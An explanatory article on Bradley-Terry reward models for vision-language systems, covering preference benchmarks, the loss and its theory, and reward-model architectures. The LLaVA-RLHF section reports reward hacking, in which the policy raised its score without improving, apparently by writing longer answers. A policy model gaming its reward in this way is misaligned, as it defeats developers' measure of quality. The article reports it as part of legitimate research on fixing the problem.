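# Bradley-Terry reward models for vision-language preference learning

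## Preference pairs, reward models and vision-language models

A Bradley-Terry reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a single numerical score to a candidate output, such as an answer to a question or a generated image. People compare pairs of candidates and say which they prefer, and training adjusts the model until the preferred ones tend to score higher. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. Developers of systems that handle images and text use such reward models to pick the best of several outputs and to train the systems themselves.

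Many of those systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are commercial examples, and Qwen2-VL is an open one. A vision encoder converts the image into a form that a language model can process along with the text. A VLM's answer to a question about an image can be fluent and still mention an object that is not in the image, an error that researchers call hallucination. A person or model judging the answer has to check it against the image, because the text alone does not reveal the error.

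### One pair, from annotation to use

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) includes a simple example. The image shows a junction with two red traffic signals and a sign with arrows between them. The question is how many directions a car waiting there could take once the light turns green. One answer is three (straight on, left or right), with the sign cited as evidence, and the other is two, with no reason given.

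For pairs of this sort, the researchers drew two VLMs at random from a list of six and had each write an answer. Three annotators, recruited through the company Surge AI, each judged whether the first answer was correct, whether the second was correct, and which was better, with "about equal" as an option. A majority vote settled each judgement. If the annotators split three ways on the comparison, or if "about equal" won, the researchers discarded the pair. In the traffic-light case, one answer is right and the other wrong, so the pair entered the dataset as a correct answer against an incorrect one. Where both answers are right or both are wrong, the comparison alone determines which is preferred, as it did for two captions of a bunch of carrots in the same dataset.

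A preference pair contains the prompt (image and question), the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It omits the annotators' votes, so it does not show whether one annotator dissented or whether the chosen answer won narrowly.

A researcher can use the pair to test or train a reward model. To test one, she hides the label, runs the model on both answers and checks whether it scores "three" higher. To train one, she uses the label to adjust the model's parameters until "three" scores above "two". Yasunaga and colleagues built their pairs for testing. Training sets have the same format and are often much larger. MM-RLHF, for example, holds 120,000 human comparisons, according to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). After training, the model scores answers about images when no annotator has seen either, and researchers use its scores in place of annotators'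 judgments.

### Answers about images, and images themselves

The traffic-light pair is an example of what *MSRL* (2026), a paper on training multimodal reward models, calls visual understanding. The prompt includes an image, both candidates are text, and the judge decides which text fits the image better. In visual generation, the prompt is a description, and the candidates are images or videos that a generator made from it. Image editing combines the two, since the prompt contains one or more images and an instruction, and the candidates are images.

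Labels are easier to get for text answers than for generated images, because a question about a picture often has a right answer and exam-style datasets include an answer key. Requests for pictures have no such key, and Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) note in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* that images are hard to verify automatically. Their annotators rate each generated image for faithfulness to the instruction, overall quality and, where the image contains lettering, whether the lettering is correct. For an edit, they also rate faithfulness to the original picture. They state an overall preference only after giving these ratings.

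Other benchmarks add further criteria. VideoGen-RewardBench, which *Omni-Reward* (2025) lists among the tests for video, covers motion quality, visual quality and the match to the text. MJ-Bench, a benchmark for image generation, includes safety and social bias, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). One image can look better while another follows the prompt more closely. A single preference label records which image was preferred overall, but not how the criteria were weighed.

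### Two designs and two uses

A reward model is any model that evaluates candidate outputs, where the evaluations are used to select outputs or train another model. Two designs recur in vision-language work.

A scalar reward model takes the prompt and one candidate and outputs one number through a reward head, a small layer or network that turns the model's internal state into a score. Training usually uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the preferred candidate's score above the rejected one's. Papers such as *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) call this design discriminative.

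A generative verifier gives its judgment by producing tokens for yes or no, a score, or the letter of the better candidate, sometimes after written reasoning. Anyone can make one by prompting an existing VLM. Yasunaga and colleagues tested only generative verifiers because they found few public VLM reward models with a scoring head.

Scalar reward models are pointwise, meaning that they score each candidate separately. Generative verifiers can also be pointwise, or they can be pairwise, reading both candidates together and choosing the better one. A pairwise verdict may change when the order of the candidates is swapped. Researchers call this position bias, and it cannot affect pointwise scores.

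The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Li, Fan and colleagues trace to papers by Christiano and colleagues (2017) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022). People compare outputs, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The model they want to improve, called the policy, then generates answers to new prompts. The reward model scores each answer, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy. The steps are the same when the policy is an image generator, except that the reward model scores pictures. The policy learns from the annotators' labels only through the reward model's scores, so the algorithm reinforces an overrated answer as strongly as one that deserves the same score.

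Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The system samples N candidates for one prompt and returns the one the reward model selects, so it must generate N outputs to deliver one. Hu and colleagues and Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, both use N = 8 in their tests. A scalar reward model scores all eight candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A pairwise judge compares two candidates at a time, so Hu and colleagues run a knockout tournament, which takes seven matches for eight candidates. The judge's preferences might form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the winner then depends on how the candidates are paired. Scores can't form a cycle because they are transitive, meaning that if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. People's preferences aren't necessarily transitive.

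### What the three main benchmarks contain

Researchers compare reward models on fixed collections of labelled pairs, and three such collections turn up again and again.

VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs of text answers, each pair responding to a question about a single image. Hallucination accounts for 749 pairs, reasoning for 318 and general requests for 183. The hallucination and general pairs come from five existing preference datasets, and some of their labels are human votes. In VLFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4V picked the preferred answer. In POVID, the rejected answer is a good description into which researchers injected errors.

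Li, Wei and colleagues looked for hard pairs by having four small VLMs judge each pair three times, with the answers in shuffled order. They selected only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong. Graduate students among the authors then checked the labels, discarded ambiguous cases and kept 932. For the reasoning pairs, commercial models answered questions from two existing test sets, GPT-4o drafted a preference label for each pair of answers, and the authors checked those labels.

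Most of the benchmark's pairs passed that filter because the four small models failed on them, so a judge with the same weaknesses can score well below the 50% expected from guessing. RLAIF-V, one of the five source datasets, is also used as a training set. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in the released benchmark overlap with it, so a reward model trained on RLAIF-V may have seen about a quarter of the test.

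Multimodal RewardBench is roughly four times as large, with 5,211 triplets of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer. Later papers such as *BaseReward* (2025) round this to 5,000. Here too, the prompts include images and the answers are text.

| Area | Pairs | Chosen against rejected | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | Correct against incorrect long answer or caption | Three annotators |
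| General preference | 654 | Better against worse, both correct or both incorrect | Three annotators |
| Knowledge | 630 | Correct against incorrect exam answer | Answer key, plus three experts who check the reasoning |
| Reasoning | 1,096 | Correct against incorrect maths (514) or code (582) | Maths: answer key plus experts. Code: existing solutions and an automatic check |
| Safety | 1,008 | Unbiased against biased answer (508), right against wrong verdict on a hateful meme (500) | Fixed rule or answer key |
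| Visual question answering | 1,200 | Right against wrong short answer | Answer key |

Yasunaga and colleagues describe the benchmark as expert-annotated, but by the counts in the table, that is true of 2,421 pairs. The other 2,790 take their labels from existing data or simple rules. For bias, "unclear" is the right reply when someone asks whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor. For some of the code, the researchers compiled what a VLM had written and rejected it if the resulting image looked too unlike the target. The lack of expert labels matters less when the answer is clear-cut, since a multiple-choice question does not need three experts to say which option is correct. But it means the benchmark measures a judge's ability to spot wrong answers more than it measures taste.

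The public release contains 4,711 pairs, 500 fewer than the paper's count, because a restrictive licence kept the hateful-meme pairs out. Overall results on the public version are therefore not directly comparable with those in the paper.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 shifts the focus mainly to generated images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, interleaved generation (stories or how-to guides that mix text and pictures) and multimodal reasoning, where an answer may include sketches as well as text. For the three generation tasks, nine VLM judges screened the candidate pairs, and Hu and colleagues dropped every pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three Surge AI annotators rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers then removed pairs with widely scattered ratings, an average close to the middle of the scale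 or a tied majority vote. About half remained. Annotators agreed with one another on 95.6% of these, partly because the pairs they had disagreed about were already removed.

For the reasoning task, the annotators judged answers one at a time, and the researchers built pairs afterwards. A preferred answer has the right result and reasoning that all three annotators accepted. A rejected answer either has the wrong result or reaches the right one by reasoning that all three faulted.

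All three benchmarks require only a choice between two candidates. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces one that requires more, with 240 image prompts and eight answers to each. Annotators rank the eight answers from best to worst, so each ranking contains 28 pairs.

### How pairwise accuracy works

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred candidate higher. For a prompt x with chosen candidate y⁺ and rejected candidate y⁻, a scalar reward model r gets the pair right when r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻). The size of the margin doesn't affect accuracy, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10.

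Benchmarks control for position bias in pairwise judges in different ways. Yasunaga and colleagues shuffled the two answers once, when building the dataset. Li, Wei and colleagues ask the judge five times in random order and take the majority verdict. Hu and colleagues run every pair in both orders and count the two verdicts separately, so a judge that always picks the first candidate scores exactly 50%. The order of the answers doesn't affect a scalar reward model's score.

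Papers also differ in how they score ties. Li, Fan and colleagues give an exact tie half a point. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* has no tied human labels left after filtering, so a judge that declares a tie is marked wrong. For pointwise models, *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports accuracy over the non-tied predictions and puts the tie-aware results in an appendix. A hypothetical model that gets 60 of 100 pairs right, gets 20 wrong and ties on 20 has an accuracy of 70% if ties earn half a point, 60% if they count as wrong and 75% if they are excluded. The choice of rule matters a good deal for a verifier that writes whole-number scores, which can tie often, but less for a reward head, which outputs a real number and will seldom tie.

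Overall accuracy pools all the pairs, so large categories dominate. Macro average accuracy is the mean of the per-category accuracies, with each category weighted equally. The two can differ considerably on VL-RewardBench because hallucination makes up 60% of the pairs. A hypothetical reward model with 80% accuracy on hallucination and 60% on each of the other two categories would have an overall accuracy of 72% and a macro average of 66.7%. Li, Wei and colleagues report both and recommend the macro average. The overall figure for Multimodal RewardBench weights every pair equally, which gives visual question answering, the largest area, nearly twice as much weight as general preference. In Multimodal RewardBench 2, the four tasks are the same size, so the two averages are equal.

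## The Bradley-Terry model and its training loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item i a positive number pᵢ, its strength, and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Work on reward models mostly uses the logarithm of the strength, rᵢ = log pᵢ, which can be any real number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by pᵢ turns the formula into

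P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A scalar reward model outputs the number r, and "i beats j" means that an annotator prefers answer i to answer j.

### Where the formula comes from

Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had already proposed a similar model in 1927, for judgements such as which of two weights feels heavier. His model uses the cumulative normal distribution in place of σ. The two models usually give very similar fits, so the choice between them matters little.

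In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the formula differently, from an axiom about choosing one item from a set. The axiom implies that a person picks item i with probability equal to its strength pᵢ divided by the sum of the strengths of all items in the set. The ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two items therefore stays the same regardless of which other items are in the set. With only two items, Luce's formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, which is why some authors add his name to the model.

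In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that i beats j are pᵢ/pⱼ, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If annotators prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. It also rules out preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The same formula also follows from a story about noisy judgement. Suppose an annotator's impression of answer i is uᵢ = rᵢ + gᵢ, where rᵢ is the answer's true utility and gᵢ is a random error, and she picks the answer that makes the better impression. Let the errors be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a value of at most t is exp(−exp(−t)). Since pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), the probability that uᵢ is at most u is exp(−pᵢ exp(−u)), and differentiating gives its density, pᵢ exp(−u) exp(−pᵢ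 exp(−u)). Answer i wins at impression u if uⱼ falls below u, which has probability exp(−pⱼ exp(−u)). Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible u gives

P(i beats j) = ∫ pᵢ exp(−u) exp(−(pᵢ + pⱼ) exp(−u)) du

The substitution z = exp(−u) reduces this to the integral of pᵢ exp(−(pᵢ + pⱼ)z) from zero to infinity, which is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). The difference between two independent Gumbel errors of equal scale therefore follows a logistic distribution. Using normal errors instead gives Thurstone's model. If the Gumbel errors have scale s instead of 1, the probability becomes σ((rᵢ − rⱼ)/s), and dividing the utilities by s restores the standard form.

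Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, apply this derivation to annotation. They treat the error as a bias belonging to the annotator, so that each annotator's verdict on a pair is fixed and the randomness comes from which annotator happens to receive it. Spelled out, the assumptions are these:

- Each answer to a prompt has a single true utility, which is the same for everyone.
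- An annotator adds her own error to each utility and picks the higher total. She never declares a tie.
- The errors on the two answers are independent, and they come from a Gumbel distribution of the same scale for every prompt, answer and annotator.
- One label tells us nothing about the errors behind another.

The assumption of equal scale looks the least plausible. Annotators will seldom disagree when they can check an answer against a road sign, but they may split evenly when comparing two accurate captions. A Bradley-Terry model can represent this difference only as a large score gap in the first case and a small one in the second. The score gap therefore combines how much better an answer is with how easily people can tell.

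### The loss and its gradient

In training, annotators have supplied the outcomes and the scores are the unknowns. The standard approach is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product, over all pairs, of σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimise. With d for the margin r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), the loss on one pair is

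loss = −log σ(d) = log(1 + exp(−d))

This is logistic regression on differences between scores, as Zhao notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory.

In the traffic-light question, if a reward model scores "three" at 2.0 and "two" at 0.5, the margin is 1.5. If the annotators preferred "three", the model's probability for their choice is σ(1.5) = 0.818 and the loss is 0.201. If they preferred "two", the margin is −1.5, the probability is 0.182 and the loss is 1.701. The two losses differ by exactly 1.5, the size of the margin. For a badly misranked pair, the loss grows almost one-for-one with the size of the margin, so a wrong label produces a large loss when the model scores the correct answer much higher.

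The derivative of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). A gradient descent step therefore raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's in proportion to 1 − σ(d), the probability the model assigned to the opposite preference.

| Margin d | Probability of the observed label | Loss | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −1.5 | 0.182 | 1.701 | 0.818 |
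| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A pair with a margin of 6 has about 1/330 of the influence of a pair with a margin of −1.5. Most of the learning comes from pairs the model ranks wrongly or can barely separate. This is usually desirable, but a mislabelled pair is indistinguishable from a misranked one and receives the same large update.

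Those strengths describe the pull on the scores. The pull on the network's parameters θ has a second factor:

gradient = −(1 − σ(d)) × ∇θ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The second factor measures how much a change in the parameters moves the two scores apart, and it can be small even when the ranking is wrong. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, calculate it for a linear reward head, r = w·h + b, where h is the vector the language model computes for the prompt and answer. The gradient for w has length (1 − σ(d)) × ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, so it shrinks as the two vectors approach each other. For the rest of the network, they derive an upper bound on the gradient with the same distance factor, assuming the network responds smoothly.

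They checked this on RewardBench, a benchmark of text-only pairs. Among pairs with nearly the same margin, gradients grew steadily with the distance between the vectors. Reasoning pairs, where a right answer may differ from a wrong one by a single mistake, had the closest vectors and produced the weakest updates. Their fix, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its vectors, relative to a running average that keeps the typical weight near one. They trained reward models on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with 80,000 pairs at a time, and report gains of over 5% on the reasoning category.

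This method requires no new architecture. Xie and colleagues tested it only on text, but the problem plausibly carries over to images, since two captions that differ in one invented object are also nearly identical. However, two nearly identical answers may be equally good, which makes the label nearly random, and dividing by the distance amplifies the effect of those labels too. Xie and colleagues argue for the method on well-curated data, where a small distance more often indicates a hard pair than a meaningless one.

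### Scores have no fixed zero

Only the margin enters the loss. Add any constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, and it cancels:

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The constant can differ between prompts. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 for the traffic-light answers give the same probability of 0.818 and the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. Zhao states this as a proposition and concludes that nobody should read a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

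So if "three" scores 2.0 on the traffic-light question and a caption of the carrots scores 3.1, the caption isn't necessarily the better answer. The labels also don't justify a rule such as discarding every answer that scores below zero. In a trained network, the starting parameters, the architecture and the course of training determine c(x). More same-prompt labels would not determine it, because every choice of c(x) fits them equally well. c(x) doesn't affect best-of-N selection, because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

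Comparing scores across prompts requires a further convention. The classical setting has a single free constant because all the items belong to one connected tournament. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) removes this constant by making the strengths sum to 1. For a reward model, one could subtract the average score of several sampled answers to the same prompt. The result measures how an answer compares with typical answers to that prompt, but not whether those answers are good.

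The labels do constrain the spread of the scores. Doubling both traffic-light scores raises the margin from 1.5 to 3.0 and the predicted probability from 0.818 to 0.953. If 82% of annotators prefer "three", the first prediction is right and the second is overconfident.

### From players to answers

Bradley and Terry's method was meant for a fixed list of competitors who meet repeatedly. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the replies of two language models, still fits that description. Sun and colleagues report that it had collected 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. There are therefore 130 numbers to estimate, with plenty of data for each.

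In preference datasets for reward models, each answer typically appears in one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 labels. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each answer, which requires at least on the order of N log N random comparisons.

If each answer had its own freely fitted score, the estimates would not be finite. The preferred answer in a pair has won its only comparison, so raising its score always lowers the loss. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that prevents this: however the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten some item in the other. Isolated pairs do not meet this condition. A table of scores for old answers would also be useless for judging a new one.

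Sports analysts faced a version of this problem when they wanted to rate a team before it had played, so they predicted its strength from features such as its line-up or funding. In 1973 A. Springall made the score a linear function of such features, which reduces the model to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. A reward model replaces the linear function with a neural network. The network converts the prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises them, and computes the score from that. It uses the same parameters for every pair, so the score of an answer that appeared once in training also reflects what the network learned from thousands of other answers. The network can score an answer that no annotator has seen in the same way.

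The features then limit how good the scores can be. Two answers with identical embeddings get identical scores, however strongly people prefer one of them. If the vision encoder discards the arrows on the road sign, the reward head cannot learn to use them, regardless of how many labels it is trained on.

### What Sun, Shen and Ton prove

Sun and colleagues first examine whether this regression version recovers the true utilities. They take the embedding as given and study a multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) that maps it to a score. Their theorem requires that the true utility be a smooth function of the embedding and that near-unanimous comparisons be rare. It also requires that the network's depth, width and sparsity suit the amount of data, and that training end close to the lowest achievable loss.

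Under those conditions, the error in the predicted preference probabilities goes to zero as the number of labelled pairs n grows. The error here is a truncated Kullback-Leibler risk, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, capped to keep it finite. A corollary shows that, across most of the embedding space, differences between estimated scores approach differences between true utilities, so the model recovers the utilities up to an additive constant. The framework allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. If both answers in every pair share a prompt, as is usual, c(x) still cancels and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt.

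The corollary also helps in choosing which pairs to label. Its bound on the error in a score difference contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the probability of the outcome. This factor is 4 for an even pair and about 101 for a pair that goes one way 99% of the time. It is larger for lopsided pairs because their labels barely change with the score difference. A pair that splits 99 to 1 and a pair that splits 999 to 1 yield almost the same labels, but their score differences are 4.6 and 6.9. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between answers of fairly similar quality.

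The theorem offers practitioners little reassurance. The main term in its bound shrinks like n^(−k/(k + d)), where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding and k is larger for smoother utilities. With k = 4 and a hypothetical embedding of 1,000 dimensions, the exponent is about −0.004, and halving that term would take 2²⁵¹ times as much data. Reward models evidently learn something from 100,000 pairs, so real preferences must have simpler structure than the theorem assumes. The theorem shows that the Bradley-Terry loss has the right target, but it doesn't explain why modest datasets get close to it. It also doesn't cover the common practice of training the embedding along with the head.

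### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues then argue that a reward model only needs to score better answers higher, because its purpose is to find good answers. They call this property order consistency, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true utility has it. A Bradley-Terry model is trained to achieve both order consistency and accurate probabilities, which is potentially a harder problem.

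The argument holds for best-of-N selection, because squashing or stretching the scores never changes which candidate scores highest, but it doesn't hold for every kind of training. In RLHF, developers usually penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference policy, and Zhao derives the policy that maximises the score minus this penalty. This policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(r/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose "three" and "two" are the only possible answers, the reference policy finds them equally likely, and λ is 1. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the policy answers "three" 82% of the time. Doubling both scores keeps their order but raises this to 95%. The policy therefore depends on the size of the gaps between scores, though adding the same constant to every score for a prompt still wouldn't change it.

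A second difficulty is that annotators make mistakes, so matching their labels isn't the same as matching the true order. Sun and colleagues prove a loose bound connecting the two. With one choice of values in their formula, guaranteeing the true order on 75% of pairs requires the reward model to match 99.75% of the labels and the annotators to be right at least 97.3% of the time on essentially every pair. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, no reward model can match 99.75% of new labels. The case for order consistency therefore rests mostly on their experiments.

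### The classification alternative

If only the order of the answers matters, a simpler method is to train an ordinary binary classifier. Each preference pair is split into two examples, with the preferred answer labeled a win and the rejected one a loss. The classifier predicts the label from the prompt and a single answer, and its log-odds of a win serve as the score. Unlike Bradley-Terry training, this doesn't require running the same network on both answers and subtracting the scores, so the classifier can be a decision tree model or a neural network.

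This discards the information about which answers were compared. A very good answer that lost to an excellent one is recorded as a loss, just as a terrible answer would be. The classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, an answer with higher utility has a better chance against every opponent, so its average chance of winning is also higher. Answers to the same prompt therefore stay in order of utility, as long as their opponents come from the same source. Sun and colleagues prove a related inequality, that the log-odds of winning are at least the utility minus a constant, but this alone would not guarantee the order.

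They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, all on text. Six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning) wrote answers to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing "golden" reward model replaced the annotators. It labelled pairs of answers, and some labels were deliberately wrong, more often when its scores for the two answers were close. Each new reward model used fixed Gemma 2B embeddings and chose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt. They measured success by how much the golden score improved.

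Classifiers generally performed better than Bradley-Terry models, both as small neural networks and as LightGBM, a decision-tree method. With 40,000 labels, Sun and colleagues varied the error rate from 5% to 38%, a range they consider realistic for human annotators. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but classifiers' performance dropped less as errors increased. At a fixed level of annotator skill, classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

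The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry formula, giving the correct label with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between the golden scores and β sets the annotator's skill. A wrong model of the annotators therefore can't explain why the Bradley-Terry loss was outperformed when the labels were noisy. How the methods would compare on human labels, which need not follow the formula, is an open question. The experiments also used frozen embeddings and small networks, so they provide little evidence about a large vision-language model that learns its own features.

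Neither loss requires the two answers to share a prompt, and Sun and colleagues got better reward models by pairing answers to different prompts at random. Two answers that one language model writes to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, which makes labelling errors more likely. Pairing across prompts widens the gap in quality. For normally distributed utilities, Sun and colleagues calculate that only 67.5% of same-prompt labels would be correct if the standard deviation of the utilities equals the scale of the annotators' error, 1/β, and 77.8% if it is twice that scale.

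They tested this explanation by controlling which answers were paired. When each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, the reward models often failed to improve selection, and pairing across prompts helped a great deal. When the pair was the best and worst of the ten, the advantage of pairing across prompts mostly disappeared. These results count against the corollary's advice to compare answers of similar quality. Close pairs carry more information about the size of a gap, but annotators get more of them wrong.

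Cross-prompt labels would also determine c(x), because the constants of two different prompts do not cancel. But a person labeling such pairs would have to decide, for example, whether an answer about traffic lights is better than a caption of some carrots, and it isn't clear what that means. The golden reward model could rank such pairs only because it assigns a score to every response. If it learned from same-prompt pairs, as most reward models do, its rankings across prompts depend partly on constants that its training labels did not determine.

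## Building a Bradley-Terry reward model on a vision-language model

To build a scalar reward model for images, a developer starts with a VLM that can already answer questions about pictures. Its vision and language parts work together, so it only has to learn scoring from the preference pairs. The developer replaces the layer that produces words with a reward head and trains the model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

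### One pair through the network

Wang, Chris and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, describe a typical design, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Here is how it would process the traffic-light pair, with the same illustrative scores as before:

1. The vision encoder divides the photograph into patches and computes a list of numbers, or feature vector, for each patch.
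2. A small network called the projector converts these features into a compact sequence of visual tokens, which are vectors that the language model can process alongside words.
3. The language model processes the visual tokens, the question and the answer "three" as one sequence. Layer by layer, it updates the vector at each position, using information from that position and earlier ones. The vectors that come out of the last layer are the hidden states.
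4. The reward head takes the hidden state at the last token of the answer and turns it into a score of 2.0.
5. The same network, with the same parameters, processes the photograph and question again, this time with the answer "two". The score is 0.5.
6. The margin is 1.5 and the loss 0.201, as before, and training adjusts the parameters using the gradients from both runs.

The last token is a natural place to read the score because it is the only position with access to the whole answer. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* instead averages the hidden states of all the tokens. The choice seems to matter little. *You Only Judge Once* tests both methods on a model that scores several answers together, and reports an average accuracy over six benchmarks of 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with averaging.

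The simplest reward head is the linear one from the previous section, r = w·h + b, where the hidden state h is the head's input. For Molmo2-4B, the main backbone in *You Only Judge Once*, w contains 2,560 weights. The margin is w·(h⁺ − h⁻), so anything that the photograph and question contribute equally to both hidden states cancels. The photograph therefore affects the margin only by changing the difference between the two answers' hidden states.

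Some developers use a two-layer head with a nonlinear function between the layers. In the same six-benchmark comparison, a linear head scored 64.0%, and two-layer heads scored between 60.5% and 64.8%, depending on the function. *BaseReward* also favours a two-layer head.

Developers usually freeze the vision encoder, keeping its parameters fixed during training. Wang and colleagues freeze it to preserve what it learned from a huge collection of images and text, and they train the projector, the language model and the head. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* freezes both the encoder and the projector. The Molmo2-4B model keeps its vision encoder frozen and adapts the language model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the original weights. A developer can even freeze the whole backbone and train only a linear head. Freezing more parameters reduces the compute needed for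 training, but a frozen encoder will still miss any visual details it missed before.

### LLaVA-RLHF and the captions

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) present LLaVA-RLHF, an early system of this kind, as the first large multimodal model trained with RLHF. (They are a different group from Sun, Shen and Ton in the previous section.) They collected 10,000 human preferences for about $3,000. Crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only if the two tied. The reward model started from the fine-tuned VLM that had written the answers and had a linear head on the last token.

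The VLM that the reward model started from connected images and text poorly, which is partly why it hallucinated, and the reward model inherited this weakness. In preliminary runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers, so the policy could raise its score without improving, a problem known as reward hacking. Collecting new human labels as the policy changed would have been expensive, and Sun and colleagues saw no guarantee that it would make the reward model better at judging images.

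The reward model instead received written facts about the image, both in training and when scoring the policy's answers. These were five human-written captions for each photograph from COCO, a standard image collection, and annotators' explanations of the answer for questions from the A-OKVQA dataset. If an answer mentions a dog and none of the captions do, the reward model can detect the mismatch by comparing text with text, which is much easier for it than checking the photograph.

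The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter policy. LLaVA-Bench rates general answer quality, and MMHal-Bench has 96 questions written to provoke hallucinations.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | None | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with added facts | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

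A larger reward model led to answers that GPT-4, the judge for both benchmarks, rated higher, but it didn't reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to write longer answers. The version with added facts did better, though the captions may not be the only reason. It also penalised long answers and wrong choices on questions with an answer key, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. The method also needs captions for every image it scores, which a photograph uploaded by a user won't have. Even when captions exist, they may leave out the detail that matters. For example, five captions of the junction could all mention the red lights but not the arrows.

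### IXC-2.5-Reward

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* introduces IXC-2.5-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on the VLM InternLM-XComposer2.5. Its training data covers text, images and video, and comes partly from public preference datasets, including VLFeedback and RLAIF-V for images and UltraFeedback for text. The paper doesn't give the total number of preference pairs.

The developers built the rest from question-and-answer data in areas such as documents, mathematics and video. They used the existing reference answer as the chosen answer. They then generated several other answers with InternLM-XComposer2.5 and kept those worse than the reference as rejected answers. They used GPT-4o to make this comparison for general questions and images containing a lot of text. For mathematics and instruction following, they used a program to check each answer against the reference solution.

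This is an inexpensive way to produce labels, but the chosen and rejected answers in the new data come from different sources, so a reward model might learn to recognise the VLM's writing style as well as its mistakes. The developers guarded against one such shortcut by removing pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. They then trained the language model and the head together in a single stage.

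The developers used the finished reward model to train a chat model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The chat model's score rose from 37.5 to 74.6 on WildVision, a benchmark of real users' requests, and from 45.8 to 54.8 on MM-Vet v2. Results on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed roughly the same, as intended, because the developers had concentrated on conversation.

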